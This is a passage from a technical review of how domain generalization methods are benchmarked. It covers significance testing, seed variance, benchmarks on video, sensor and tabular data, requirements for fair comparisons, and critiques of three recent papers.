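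Some leads over ERM on single datasets are significant, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz presumably tested the averages over all seven datasets when they found no significant lead. On OfficeHome, CORAL leads by 2.2 points, with a *t* of 5.2 and a p-value of about 0.007. Its average lead is 0.9 points, which gives a *t* of about 2.8 if the errors on different datasets are independent, almost exactly at the threshold for significance. Nearly two thirds of the variance in that comparison comes from ERM's noisy score on Terra Incognita.

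### How many repetitions does a one-point gain need?

Suppose a method really is δ points better than ERM and that single runs of both have a standard deviation of σ. To have an 80% chance of finding the difference at the 0.05 level, each method needs roughly

$$n\approx 16\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

repetitions. The table gives the numbers for a true gain of one point, with a small correction for estimating σ from the same runs.

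| Standard deviation of one run | Chance of finding the gain with 3 repetitions | Repetitions needed per method | Example with about this variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 46% | 6 | CORAL on PACS |
| 1.0 | 16% | 17 | Mixup on PACS |
| 1.5 | 10% | 37 | RSC on PACS |
| 6.4 | 5% | about 640 | ERM on Camelyon17 |

The first three examples are from DomainBed, which uses three repetitions. That is too few even in the best of these cases, so a non-significant result there is weak evidence that a method doesn't help. Using 17 repetitions would require training about 330,000 networks instead of 58,000.

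Pairing runs can reduce the number needed. If both methods use the same data split and the same seed in each repetition, an unusually easy split raises both scores, and most of its effect cancels in the difference. With σ at 1 point and a correlation of 0.5 between the paired scores, 10 pairs are enough, compared with 17 runs per method without pairing. Readers can't run a paired test on published means and standard errors, because it requires the scores of the individual runs.

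Bouthillier and colleagues recommend asking how often one method would beat the other in a single paired run. They count a method as better if the data rule out a 50% chance and are compatible with a chance above 75%. Under a normal distribution, 75% corresponds to a gain of about one standard deviation. They calculate that researchers need 29 runs to detect such a gain 95% of the time.

In their simulations, comparing one run of each method missed about 75% of the meaningful improvements and falsely detected an improvement in about 10% of the cases with no real difference. Their test, with 50 runs per method, reduced these rates to about 30% and 5%.

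### Thirteen methods and one baseline

A researcher who compares many methods with ERM will probably find a false winner sooner or later. With thirteen independent tests at the 0.05 level and no real differences, the chance of at least one false finding is

$$1-0.95^{13}\approx 0.49$$

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. With thirteen tests, each p-value has to be below 0.0038. CORAL's clearest lead in DomainBed, on OfficeHome, would not meet that threshold.

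The 49% doesn't apply exactly to DomainBed, because all thirteen comparisons use the same ERM score. If ERM has an unlucky set of runs, every other method looks better at once. When all the scores have the same standard error, the shared baseline gives any two of the differences a correlation of 0.5. The chance of at least one false finding then falls to about 33%, but the expected number of false findings stays the same. So when there are any false findings, there are about two on average instead of 1.3. Dunnett's test, a standard procedure for comparing several treatments with one control, accounts for this correlation and is less strict than Bonferroni.

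The problem spreads when papers copy baseline scores. The DiWA paper takes its ERM and CORAL scores from DomainBed, as many others do, so all of these papers depend on the same three repetitions of ERM. If ten of them report a gain over ERM, those results are not independent confirmations.

Results on several datasets can add evidence, but DG papers use few datasets. SWAD beat the rerun ERM on all five datasets in its comparison. If a coin toss decided the winner on each dataset, one of the two methods would win all five 6% of the time, so winning all five would not reach the 0.05 level in a test that only counts wins. Bouthillier and colleagues note that rank tests have little power with so few datasets. For small collections, they prefer a rule that accepts a method only if it improves on every dataset, after correcting for the number of tests.

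### MMDG-Bench's ranking under three seeds

In 2026, *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* introduced MMDG-Bench, a benchmark for models that combine video, audio and other inputs. The paper analyzes how seeds affect rankings on HAC, a dataset of actions performed by humans, animals and cartoon characters. The table shows five of the nine methods, each trained on video and audio with three seeds.

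| Method | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Rank under each seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOOSA | 70.95 | 1.26 | 2, 2, 1 |
| SimMMDG | 70.81 | 1.13 | 1, 1, 2 |
| CMRF | 69.35 | 1.54 | 5, 3, 6 |
| ERM | 68.93 | 1.59 | 6, 5, 7 |
| NEL | 67.94 | 1.80 | 9, 9, 9 |

Of the nine methods, MOOSA and SimMMDG took the top two places under every seed, and NEL always came last. CMRF ranged from third to sixth, and GMP from fifth to eighth. MOOSA has the highest mean but came first under only one seed, so its lead of 0.14 points over SimMMDG is almost no evidence of which is better.

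The MMDG-Bench paper treats MOOSA's lead of 2.02 points over ERM as marginal partly because it is comparable to the standard deviations. A comparison of means should use the standard error instead. With three runs each, the standard error of the difference is 1.17 points, which gives a *t* of 1.7 and a p-value of about 0.16. With ten runs each and the same means and standard deviations, the lead would be clearly significant.

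Even that p-value depends on how the paper calculated the 1.59 for ERM. It is the average of ERM's standard deviations on the three test domains (1.78, 1.71 and 1.29), and MOOSA's 1.26 matches the same calculation except for rounding. That average equals the standard deviation of the mean accuracy only if the accuracies on the three domains are perfectly correlated. If they vary independently, the standard deviation of the mean is about 0.9 for ERM and 0.8 for MOOSA, and the p-value for MOOSA's lead drops to about 0.04.

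The stable ranks at the top and bottom are unlikely to come from the seeds alone. If the nine methods were equally good, the same pair would take the top two places under all three seeds about once in 1,300 tries. But MMDG-Bench searched for a configuration only once per method and retrained only the chosen one. Any advantage from a lucky search carries over to every seed, so a new search could still change the order.

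### A dataset where seeds matter more than methods

Camelyon17, a dataset in WILDS, is the clearest example of large seed variation. The task is to decide whether a tissue image from a hospital not included in training shows a tumour. *WILDS* (2020) reports that ERM was consistently accurate on held-out images from the training hospitals, but its accuracy on the test hospital had a standard deviation of 6.4 points over ten seeds. The WILDS leaderboard therefore specifies ten seeds for Camelyon17, compared with three for its other datasets.

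*Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation* (2022) lists results for several methods:

| Camelyon17 | Validation hospital | Test hospital |
|---|---|---|
| V-REx | 82.3 ± 1.3 | 71.5 ± 8.3 |
| ERM | 84.9 ± 3.1 | 70.3 ± 6.4 |
| GroupDRO | 85.5 ± 2.2 | 68.4 ± 7.3 |
| IRM | 86.2 ± 1.4 | 64.2 ± 8.1 |
| CORAL | 86.2 ± 1.4 | 59.5 ± 7.7 |

ERM's ±6.4 matches the standard deviation in *WILDS*, so the ± values are probably standard deviations over ten seeds. If so, V-REx's lead of 1.2 points over ERM is far too small to distinguish from chance. CORAL's deficit of 10.8 points has a standard error of 3.2 and a p-value of about 0.003, so it is hard to explain by variation between seeds. That deficit would not be significant if the ± values were standard errors (*t* = 1.1) or standard deviations over only three seeds (*t* = 1.9).

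*Accuracy on the Line* (2021) found that networks that scored 95% on the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95% on the test hospital. The differences between networks were still large after averaging ten runs of each. One proposed cause is that many test images resemble each other, so a model tends to get whole groups of them right or wrong. In an experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, filling the test set with altered copies of a few images increased the variation much more than doing the same to the training set.

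*Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) offers another explanation: a network can learn several ways of recognizing tumours from the training images, and the seed determines which one it learns. The paper's own ERM baseline, however, hardly varied across seeds, perhaps because the experiment reused features from an already trained network. The explanations are compatible, since the features a network learns matter more when they affect many similar test images in the same way.

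*WILDS* also notes that training and validation data don't reliably identify the runs that will do well on the test hospital. A small set of labelled test images can identify them. In *Predicting is not Understanding*, accuracy on fewer than 1,000 such images had a correlation of 0.9987 with accuracy on the full test set. The differences between models are therefore real on that hospital's images, but using labelled test images to choose a model is oracle selection.

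In *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, pretraining on unlabelled images, including some from the test hospital, made results on Camelyon17 more consistent across seeds, although DG doesn't allow training on images from the test hospital. Data augmentation, which DG does allow, raised ERM's accuracy from 70.8% to 82.0%, a gain more than nine times V-REx's lead over ERM.

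## Does the same thing happen outside image classification?

DomainBed and most later reruns tested image classifiers, usually built on a few well-known pretrained networks. Their results might not carry over to video, sensor readings or tables. Researchers have since built similar testbeds for these kinds of data. In some, no method reliably beats ERM, but in others the best method beats it by five points or more.

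### Video, sound and text

MMDG-Bench, the 2026 benchmark for models that combine several kinds of input, covers nine methods (one of them ERM) and six datasets from three tasks:

- Action recognition: EPIC-Kitchens has eight kinds of action, filmed from the wearer's point of view in three kitchens, and HAC has humans, animals and cartoon characters. The inputs are video, audio and optical flow, which records movement between frames.
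- Fault diagnosis: HUST Motor has vibration and sound recordings of motors under four operating conditions.
- Sentiment analysis: CMU-MOSI, CMU-MOSEI and CH-SIMS each have video, audio and text, and each serves as one domain.

All methods share the same data splits, backbones, optimizers and training-domain validation. Each method is tried with its default hyperparameters and ten random settings on each dataset, and the best setting is retrained with two more seeds. The study involved training 7,402 networks. The table shows each method's accuracy lead over ERM. For action recognition, the inputs are video and audio.

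| Minus ERM | EPIC-Kitchens | HAC | HUST Motor | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOOSA | +3.98 | +2.02 | +8.33 | +0.97 |
| CMRF | +3.84 | +0.42 | +5.04 | +0.85 |
| SimMMDG | +3.66 | +1.88 | +3.93 | −0.95 |
| JAT | +3.20 | +0.82 | +0.98 | +0.51 |
| MBCD | +5.09 | +1.24 | −0.76 | −3.29 |
| GMP | +2.85 | −0.21 | +7.57 | −3.28 |
| NEL | +1.53 | −0.99 | +0.65 | −5.65 |
| RNA-Net | −0.41 | −0.18 | +0.33 | +0.26 |
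| ERM's accuracy | 59.78 | 68.93 | 69.90 | 65.63 |

*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* describes these gains as marginal and ERM as frequently matching or outperforming recent methods. That is true of sentiment analysis, where the best method gains less than a point, but not of action recognition. The benchmark tests each action dataset with four combinations of inputs, for a total of eight comparisons. ERM comes last of the nine methods in six of them, and the other methods beat it in 60 of 64 pairings. These pairings aren't independent, because the eight in each comparison share one ERM score. In DomainBed, by contrast, only four of thirteen methods scored above ERM.

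The benchmark also trains a model on the test domain itself, as a rough ceiling. On EPIC-Kitchens this model scores 71.05%, so MBCD closes 45% of the gap between ERM and the ceiling. On HUST Motor, MOOSA closes 28% of the gap and gains 6.8 to 9.1 points in each of the four operating conditions. The best method closes only 8% of the gap on HAC and 10% in sentiment analysis.

The larger gains may depend on the network, though. The main experiments on action recognition use convolutional networks. When five of the methods ran on transformers instead, MBCD's lead on EPIC-Kitchens fell from 5.09 points to 0.69, and the best gain on HAC was 1.50 points. MOOSA fell below ERM on both datasets. On EPIC-Kitchens, ERM itself scored 3.8 points lower with the transformers, so the smaller lead there can't be explained by a stronger backbone, which often leaves less for a method to add.

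Part of MBCD's lead may also come from weight averaging. MBCD trains its network with the help of a second copy, whose weights are a moving average of the first network's weights. The baseline is plain ERM, so the comparison has the same problem as comparing SWAD-based methods with ERM alone.

The search could also have made the gains too small. The MMDG-Bench paper acknowledges that ten random trials may miss a method's best setting, but argues that this affects all methods equally and so can't have produced the small gains over ERM. The effect isn't quite equal, because ERM has fewer hyperparameters than methods that add losses and modules to it, and ten trials therefore search its settings more thoroughly.

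The claim that no method wins everywhere has much better support than the word "marginal". MBCD ranks first on EPIC-Kitchens with video and audio, but last in fault diagnosis and eighth in sentiment analysis. GMP ranks eighth on HAC and second on HUST Motor. MOOSA is the exception, with three first places and one second place in the table, but it lost that position when the backbone changed.

On HAC, all of these differences are small compared with the effect of pretraining. A large CLIP model with no training on the source domains scores 91.08% there, 20 points more than MOOSA. The same model scores 32.95% on EPIC-Kitchens, far below ERM, so CLIP's web pretraining helps much more with cartoon characters than with kitchen actions.

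### Movement sensors

Human activity recognition uses sensors on the body, such as a phone's accelerometer, to tell whether someone is walking, sitting or climbing stairs. In *HAROOD*, Lu, Zhu and Wang (2025) compared sixteen methods on six sensor datasets. They tested on people, sensor positions, datasets and stretches of time held out from training. They gave each method 20 hyperparameter settings, three repeats and two kinds of network, training 88,320 networks in total.

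With the convolutional network, ERM++ ranks first and ERM 11th. With the transformer, ERM++ drops to 14th, while ANDMask and LAG rise from 14th and 12th into the top three. Lu and colleagues order the methods by summing their ranks over all tasks, so these positions don't show how far apart the methods are. A separate table gives accuracies at different window lengths (the number of readings the network receives at once) on EMG, a dataset of muscle signals from hand gestures. Its domains are successive stretches of the recordings.

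| Window length | ERM | Fish | Fishr | CORAL | VREx | ERM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 75.4 | 77.7 | 77.4 | 77.0 | 62.7 | 64.7 |
| 200 | 72.8 | 79.0 | 76.3 | 74.7 | 65.2 | 69.4 |
| 500 | 75.6 | 78.5 | 79.1 | 76.0 | 76.1 | 73.3 |

Fish and Fishr, which are designed to make the training gradients of different domains more alike, beat ERM by 2.1 to 6.2 points at every window length. VREx trails ERM by 12.7 points with the shortest window and leads it by 0.5 with the longest. Window length, a preprocessing choice that many readers would skip over, can therefore determine whether VREx looks much worse than ERM or about as good. The table has no error bars, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

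Lu and colleagues write that ERM++ dominates the tests across time with the convolutional network, but it trails ERM in every row of this table. The table may show results from the other network, or ERM++'s strong results may come from the other datasets. MLDG scores about 25% on the same six-class task, which suggests that its training failed. Lu and colleagues suspect that their search missed good settings for MLDG in the convolutional experiments.

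HAROOD also gives direct evidence that published gains can shrink. LAG and DDLearn were designed for activity recognition, and their original papers report that they clearly outperform competing methods. In HAROOD they rank 12th and 15th with the convolutional network. Lu and colleagues changed parts of both methods to fit the shared code. They say these changes may explain the difference, and they invite the methods' inventors to contribute their own versions.

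Napoli and Borin asked in September 2026 whether testing one method at a time misses gains that come from combinations. They used only smartphone data and varied three things:

- The training objective: ERM and twelve alternatives.
- The starting weights: random ones and four kinds of self-supervised pretraining.
- The architecture: the original network and three modifications, including DDG, which mixes several learned filters differently for each input.

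This gives 260 recipes. Napoli and Borin ran each one on four networks. Six of the test domains differ in dataset, and four differ in where on the body the phone is carried. With the hyperparameter search and three seeds, this came to 410,400 runs.

No objective on its own significantly beat ERM in either scenario. Across datasets, ERM++ came closest, with a gain of 0.8 points, and several objectives were significantly worse than ERM. DDG on its own gained 1.4 points across datasets. The best recipe across datasets, ERM++ with DDG, beat plain ERM by 2.9 points, and the best across positions, ERM++ with DDG and pretraining, beat it by 4.9 points.

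Some techniques improve accuracy only when combined. On one convolutional network, ERM++, DDG and pretraining lowered accuracy across positions by 0.5, 0.2 and 2.0 points respectively when used alone, but raised it by 5.8 points when used together.

Most of these larger gains come from a different architecture and better ordinary training, so they don't show that the usual DG objectives help. ERM with DDG scores 69.1% across datasets. Replacing ERM with FIXED, the best of the specialized objectives in that comparison, raises this to 69.4%, while replacing it with ERM++ raises it to 70.5%.

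Napoli and Borin's method of picking the best recipes also slightly overstates how accurate those recipes are. They choose hyperparameters and training steps using only the source domains, but they rank the 260 finished recipes by accuracy on the test domains. If chance made the averages vary with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the best of 260 equally good recipes would look about 0.8 points better than it is. That is too small to explain a gain of 2.9 points. Chance also can't explain why all ten of the best recipes across datasets include DDG, when only a quarter of all recipes do.

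Napoli and Borin think model selection hides further gains. With the training step chosen on source domains, leading recipes that combine all three kinds of change beat ERM by 2.0 points across positions and 2.3 across datasets. With the best step for the test domain, the gains were 7.6 and 4.3 points. But the best step's score is the highest of 100 noisy measurements, and the comparison is fair only if ERM is also evaluated at its best step.

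In both sensor studies, results depend heavily on the network, but in different ways. ERM++ does badly with the transformer in HAROOD, while Napoli and Borin report that it improves their transformer by 2.3 points across datasets.

### Tables and field data

The clearest repeat of DomainBed's result comes from tabular data. In *Wild-Tab*, Kolesnikov (2023) ran ERM and nine other methods on three large datasets. Two involve predicting a cargo ship's power use, one with synthetic data and one with real data, and the third involves predicting air temperature. The test data come from later times and from unfamiliar wind speeds or climates. Kolesnikov followed DomainBed's procedure, with 20 random hyperparameter settings and three repeats, but selected models on a validation set that also contained shifted data.

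The shifts are large enough to matter. ERM's average error is higher on shifted data than on familiar data, by 7% for the synthetic ship data, 58% for the real ship data and 29% for temperature.

| Error on shifted test data | Ship power, synthetic (kW) | Ship power, real (kW) | Temperature (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 932 ± 16 | 1576 ± 133 | 1.741 ± 0.008 |
| CORAL | 916 ± 8 | 1679 ± 184 | 1.741 ± 0.005 |
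| IB-IRM | 1136 ± 99 | 1531 ± 32 | 1.759 ± 0.003 |
| GroupDRO | 934 ± 15 | 1784 ± 63 | 1.734 ± 0.016 |

Each dataset has a different winner, and none of the winners reduces ERM's error by more than 3%. Of the ten methods, IB-IRM is best on the real ship data but worst on the synthetic data, and GroupDRO is best on temperature but worst on the real ship data. Even a shifted validation set predicts test rankings poorly. On the real ship data, IB-ERM has the lowest validation error but ranks sixth in the test. Kolesnikov concludes that no method beats ERM by a significant margin, but leaves open that better methods could.

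The idea of selecting models on separate validation domains comes from *WILDS*, a 2020 benchmark of ten real-world datasets that include medical images, satellite pictures and text written by users. Its fixed splits make results from different research groups easier to compare, and its validation domains may be closer to real deployment than held-out data from the training domains. But they can still mislead; on Camelyon17, CORAL did better than ERM on data from the validation hospital and worse on data from the test hospital.

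### Methods against spurious correlations

Researchers in a related field try to stop networks from using unreliable cues, such as the water behind a waterbird. The test groups usually occur in the training data, but some are rare there, so they judge methods by worst-group accuracy. The researchers also often have labels for each image's group.

Those labels can give a method a hidden advantage even when it doesn't train on them. Suppose that 95% of the waterbirds in a validation set are on water and 5% are on land, and that a single ERM run produces two candidate models:

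| | On water | On land | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model saved late | 98 | 20 | 94.1 |
| Model saved early | 92 | 80 | 91.4 |

A researcher who selects by average accuracy picks the late model, which has a worst-group accuracy of 20%, while one who has group labels picks the early model, which has 80%. If researchers use group labels to select their new method but not ERM, the new method could score 60 points higher even if it is no better than ERM. Comparing IRM under oracle selection with ERM under training-domain validation would inflate IRM's lead on Colored MNIST in the same way.

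*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) found that dropping examples from the common classes or groups, or giving more weight to the rare ones, matched the best methods of the time. This balancing trains faster than those methods and adds no hyperparameters. The paper also found that group labels matter most for model selection and much less during training.

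Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, measured how much the selection rule affects worst-group accuracy. They compared 20 methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records, with 16 random settings for each method and three seeds for the selected setting. On six of the datasets, selecting by average accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy 15.0 points below that of the best available model. Selecting by worst-class accuracy, which needs no group labels, reduced the gap to 1.8 points.

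When Yang and colleagues withheld group labels from every method and selected all of them by worst-class accuracy, some methods still beat ERM. ERM's worst-group accuracy averaged 59.9%. GroupDRO reached 64.5%, and simply resampling the classes evenly reached 64.3%, which agrees with Idrissi and colleagues' findings. DFR, which trains a network as usual and then retrains only the last layer on balanced data, did best at 66.2%.

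DFR's average gain of 6.3 points comes entirely from four datasets. It gains 34.1 points on CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, and between 10.7 and 19.9 on three others. On the remaining eight, it scores 0.6 points below ERM on average. Yang and colleagues attribute such differences to the kind of shift. Balancing the last layer gained 8.1 points where the main problem was a spurious correlation and 11.9 where it was rare classes. It lost 0.4 points where the test data had attributes absent from training, the case most like domain generalization.

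The share of training images that contradict the misleading cue matters as well. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Evaluation of Debiasing in Image Classification*, noticed that earlier papers mostly tested on data where this share was at most 5%. They tabulate the setups of four papers, three of which don't state how hyperparameters were chosen. Lee and colleagues reran ordinary training and eight other methods with up to 20% contradicting images. The table shows accuracy on test sets in which the cue is no longer misleading, for ordinary training and for the best of the other methods.

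| Contradicting images | Colored MNIST, ordinary | Colored MNIST, best other | Waterbirds, ordinary | Waterbirds, best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 34.6 | 66.7 | 64.2 | 78.0 |
| 5% | 81.6 | 88.7 | 73.2 | 78.0 |
| 20% | 92.8 | 92.2 | 79.2 | 79.7 |

A gain of 32 points on Colored MNIST becomes a small loss once a fifth of the images contradict the cue. The large gain holds under one protocol, but practitioners can infer little from it about milder cases. Lee and colleagues selected models by the harmonic mean of their accuracies on images that fit the cue and images that contradict it. This still requires group labels in the validation set, though ordinary training also benefits from those labels.

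Two careful reruns disagree on whether LfF beats ordinary training (ERM). LfF gives more weight to the images that a deliberately biased network gets wrong. Lee and colleagues found that it trails ERM by 7.4 points on Waterbirds with 5% contradicting images, while Yang and colleagues found that it beats ERM by 5.9 points on Waterbirds. Lee and colleagues used a network with random starting weights and measured overall accuracy on a balanced test set, whereas Yang and colleagues used pretrained weights and measured worst-group accuracy. Either difference could explain the disagreement.

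The last table compares these reruns. The number of methods includes ERM, and gains are in points of accuracy unless the table gives another unit.

| Study | Data | Methods | Tuning per method | Best gain over ERM | Stability of the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMDG-Bench | Video, audio, text, motor sensors | 9 | Default and 10 random settings | 1.0 to 8.3, depending on the dataset | Low: the leader on EPIC-Kitchens is last on HUST Motor |
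| Napoli and Borin | Smartphone sensors | 13 objectives, 260 recipes | Two learning rates and a grid for each method | 0.8 across datasets for an objective alone; 2.9 and 4.9 for recipes | Low across networks, though DDG is in most of the best recipes |
| Lu and colleagues | Body sensors | 16 | 20 settings from a grid | 2.4 to 6.2 on EMG | Low: ERM++ goes from 1st to 14th with another network |
| Kolesnikov | Tables | 10 | 20 random settings | 0.4% to 2.9% less error | Low: two methods are best on one dataset and worst on another |
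| Yang and colleagues | Images, text, medical records | 20 | 16 random settings | 6.3 in worst-group accuracy | Depends on the kind of shift |
| Lee and colleagues | Images with misleading cues | 9 | Selected by harmonic mean | 32.1 to −0.6 on Colored MNIST | Depends on the dataset and how strong the cue is |

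## What does a fair comparison require, and do recent papers meet it?

In a fair comparison, a difference in score can come only from the methods or from chance, and readers can see how large the effect of chance is. The table lists eight requirements, the error each one prevents, and an example of that error's size.

| Requirement | Error it prevents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Run the baseline and the competitors in the new method's setup | A better setup looks like a better method | RSC's lead over ERM on PACS went from +2.3 to −0.3 points |
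| Give every method the same number of trials, from comparable ranges | A larger search looks like a better method | 80 extra draws added 1.3 points to ERM on PACS under oracle selection |
| Fix the selection rule before testing, and label oracle results | Test labels help to choose the model | Oracle selection adds 6.9 points to ERM on Terra Incognita |
| Offer general techniques to every method | The new method gets credit for the technique | DANN + SWAD beats plain ERM by 3.5 points but trails ERM + SWAD by 0.1 |
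| Use more than one backbone and kind of pretraining | A gain on one network passes for a general one | MBCD's lead on EPIC-Kitchens fell from 5.1 to 0.7 points with transformers |
| Report every dataset | One dataset decides the average | GroupDRO trails ERM by 1.8 points with DomainNet and by 0.8 without it |
| Repeat the whole search | Error bars leave out luck in the search | A true standard error of 1.15 points can look like 0.58 |
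| Publish the code and every run | Nobody can find out why a result doesn't repeat | RSC's official code fell 2.0 points short of the published score |

Some of these requirements take almost no effort to meet. Researchers can state their selection rule in one sentence and publish the results of every run in a file. If the file gives the validation and test accuracy of all 60 models for a test domain, a reader can apply a different selection rule, pair the runs of two methods, or estimate what a smaller search would have found, without training anything.

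Comparable search ranges can't always be identical. *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2025) proposes GENIE, an optimizer that rescales each network weight's update according to the size of its gradient and how much that gradient fluctuates. The same learning rate therefore produces different steps in GENIE than in Adam, the optimizer that DomainBed uses, and a range that suits one may be useless for the other. It makes more sense to give each method a range of similar width around the value its inventors recommend, and to fix all the ranges before anyone sees a test result.

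GENIE is also a general technique, since it doesn't use domain labels and can train ERM as easily as any other method. Cho and colleagues report that adding it to existing DG methods improves them. If a later paper trains a new penalty with GENIE, it should train its ERM baseline with GENIE too.

### What it costs

The number of networks to train is a simple product:

$$N = M \times D \times T \times R$$

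Here *M* is the number of methods, *D* the number of test domains, *T* the number of hyperparameter settings tried and *R* the number of times the search is repeated. DomainBed uses 20 settings and three repeats, so it trains 60 networks for each method on each test domain. Yu and colleagues train 12, presumably one for each of the 10 settings they drew and two more with the best setting.

The five DomainBed datasets not based on MNIST have 22 test domains in total. The table shows how much compute several plans would need to evaluate a single method on these datasets.

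| Plan | Networks per test domain | Networks for 22 test domains | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 settings, three repeats, with leave-one-domain-out validation | 240 (360 on DomainNet) | 6,000 | – |
| 20 settings, three repeats | 60 | 1,320 | Any test of the settings on a held-out training domain |
| 20 settings once, winner trained twice more | 22 | 484 | Also luck in the search, which the error bars now miss |
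| 10 settings once, winner trained twice more | 12 | 264 | Also half of the search |
| Default setting, three seeds | 3 | 66 | Tuning |

Cutting the search from 20 draws to 10 usually does little harm. In the simple model with normally distributed accuracies, the expected maximum falls from 1.87 to 1.54 standard deviations. If the settings differ by a standard deviation of 1 point and validation accuracy has a correlation of 0.5 with test accuracy, this lowers expected test accuracy by 0.16 points. The harm is greater for a method that rarely trains well. If one setting in twenty works, the chance of finding none that work rises from 36% with 20 draws to 60% with 10. A small search therefore favours methods that train well at most settings, such as ERM.

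*Abduction—Deduction Entanglement* (Jalaldoust and Bareinboim, 2026) gives an idea of the compute required. With two H100 GPUs, a full set of 240 runs of its method, causal robust optimization (CRO), took 10 to 12 hours on OfficeHome and about 17 on PACS. That is 20 to 34 GPU-hours for one method on one dataset.

Comparing a new method with ERM and the closest competitor on the four smaller datasets takes twelve such sets of runs, or 240 to 408 GPU-hours. On a workstation with eight H100s, like the one Jalaldoust and Bareinboim used, this takes 30 to 51 hours. Simple weight averaging adds almost no time. The estimate is probably low, since CRO reuses part of its training across settings, but it suggests that a group with such a machine could run a fair comparison with two rivals.

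Researchers who run only the closest competitor cannot rank their new method against the others. They can still include copied scores in the table for context, provided they mark them as copied and base no claims on them.

DomainNet has only 6 of the 22 test domains but takes 53% of all training steps, because models train for 15,000 steps on it and 5,000 on each of the other datasets. Leaving it out cuts training by more than half, but it also removes the dataset on which DomainBed's methods differed most.

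### Three recent papers

Three papers from 2025 and 2026 show how researchers apply DomainBed's protocol. They are a small sample chosen for illustration, so they can't show how common departures from the protocol are.

CRO assumes that labels depend on an image and some hidden factors in the same way in every domain, while the hidden factors vary. It first trains a network with ERM, then freezes the features and retrains the last layer against a series of imagined domains, each made as hard as possible while remaining consistent with the training data.

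*Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proposes POGM, which trains a copy of the network on each domain for a few steps, then combines the resulting changes with learned weights. The combination is meant to agree with every domain's gradient while staying close to ERM's average. The third paper, by Vuong and colleagues, introduced SRA, which aligns features among images with similar predictions.

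| | CRO | POGM | SRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings per test domain | 20 | 20 | 9 |
| What the search covers | 12 settings of the second phase; learning rate, batch size and weight decay of the first phase fixed | Described as a random search and also as a grid search | Two penalty weights, three values each; learning rate and batch size fixed, no dropout or weight decay |
| Selection rule | Training-domain validation | Test domain in the main table | DomainBed's protocol, with a validation set |
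| Repeats | 3 | 3 in the main text, 2 in the appendix | No spread in the main table |
| Competitors | Copied from DomainBed | Apparently copied, at least ERM | ERM copied from DomainBed, and apparently others |
| Network for PACS | ResNet-50 with AugMix weights | ResNet-18 according to the appendix | ResNet-50 |

All three papers depart from at least one requirement, but their authors disclose many of the departures. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim credit the copied scores in their table captions. Do and colleagues state that their main table selects models on the test domain. Vuong and colleagues explain that they narrowed the search to save compute, following a suggestion in the SWAD paper.

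#### CRO on photographs and drawings

CRO gets the same tuning budget as the methods it is compared with: 20 hyperparameter settings, three seeds and training-domain validation. It scores 69.3% on OfficeHome, 2.8 points above DomainBed's ERM and 0.6 above CORAL. But CRO starts from AugMix weights, while the methods whose results were copied from earlier work started from standard weights. In the ERM++ experiments, AugMix weights added 1.3 points on average, about twice CRO's lead over CORAL.

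That 0.6-point lead could also be due to chance, since its standard error is about 0.65 points if the printed uncertainties are standard errors and the four test domains vary independently. On PACS, CRO scores 84.6%, 0.9 points below the copied ERM score, despite the AugMix weights.

Jalaldoust and Bareinboim could supply the missing baseline with almost no extra work, because the first phase of CRO is ordinary ERM. For each dataset, they trained twelve networks this way from the same AugMix weights and saved them for reuse. Testing those networks on the held-out domains would show what the second phase adds.

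Their reuse of the first phase is a sensible saving, but it means that all 20 settings in a repeat start from one trained network, so a larger search can't make up for an unlucky first phase. They also can't find out whether another learning rate would have produced better features.

#### CRO on Colored MNIST

CRO's most striking result is on the Colored MNIST domain where the relationship between colour and label is reversed. CRO scores 76.0%, while the methods with copied results all score about 10%. Pretrained weights can't explain the gap, because CRO used the same small network as DomainBed for this dataset.

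The result is surprising because training-domain validation favours models that use colour. But validation can only select from the models that the search produces. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim plot the errors of many CRO models, which misclassified roughly 35% to 42% of held-out images from the training domains. A model that used only colour would misclassify about 15%. If the search had included a setting that left the ERM network unchanged, training-domain validation would have picked it, and the test score would have dropped to about 10%.

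CRO therefore succeeds under this rule partly because its search range seems to contain nothing close to ERM. That can be a legitimate property of a method, but IRM's range includes settings so weak that they amount to ERM, and IRM might also do better without them.

Some of the plotted models misclassified only about 22% of the test images, but a classifier that uses only shape can't get below 25%, apart from sampling error. Those models probably use colour in the opposite direction from the training data, which helps only because this test domain reverses the relationship between colour and label. So an error below 25% doesn't prove better shape recognition.

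Jalaldoust and Bareinboim also measured how test error varies with the size of the space in which CRO changes the features, from 1 to 128 dimensions. They recommend small to moderate sizes partly on that evidence, and their hyperparameter search uses 4, 8 and 16. Using test error hardly mattered here, because it stayed flat up to 113 dimensions. For a more sensitive hyperparameter, justifying the search range with test error would amount to oracle selection, even if the final value were chosen using only training domains.

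#### SRA's claims and scores

Vuong and colleagues write that SRA outperforms all the baselines on all datasets, but their table doesn't support this. On VLCS, SRA scores 76.4%, while the other five DG methods without SWAD score between 77.5% and 78.6%. On OfficeHome, SRA scores 0.1 points below ERM and 4.5 below IB-IRM.

They also report that DANN, CDANN and SRA used the same weight on the alignment penalty, so that only the kind of alignment differed. But their scores for DANN and CDANN on PACS and OfficeHome are identical to DomainBed's, where the weight was chosen by random search. The shared weight probably applies only to the rows that add SWAD. Even there, using the same weight may not make the comparison fair, because a weight that suits one kind of alignment may be too large for another.

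### Disagreements over what is fair

A researcher could meet all eight requirements and still face objections, because people disagree about what methods should have in common.

#### One selection rule or several

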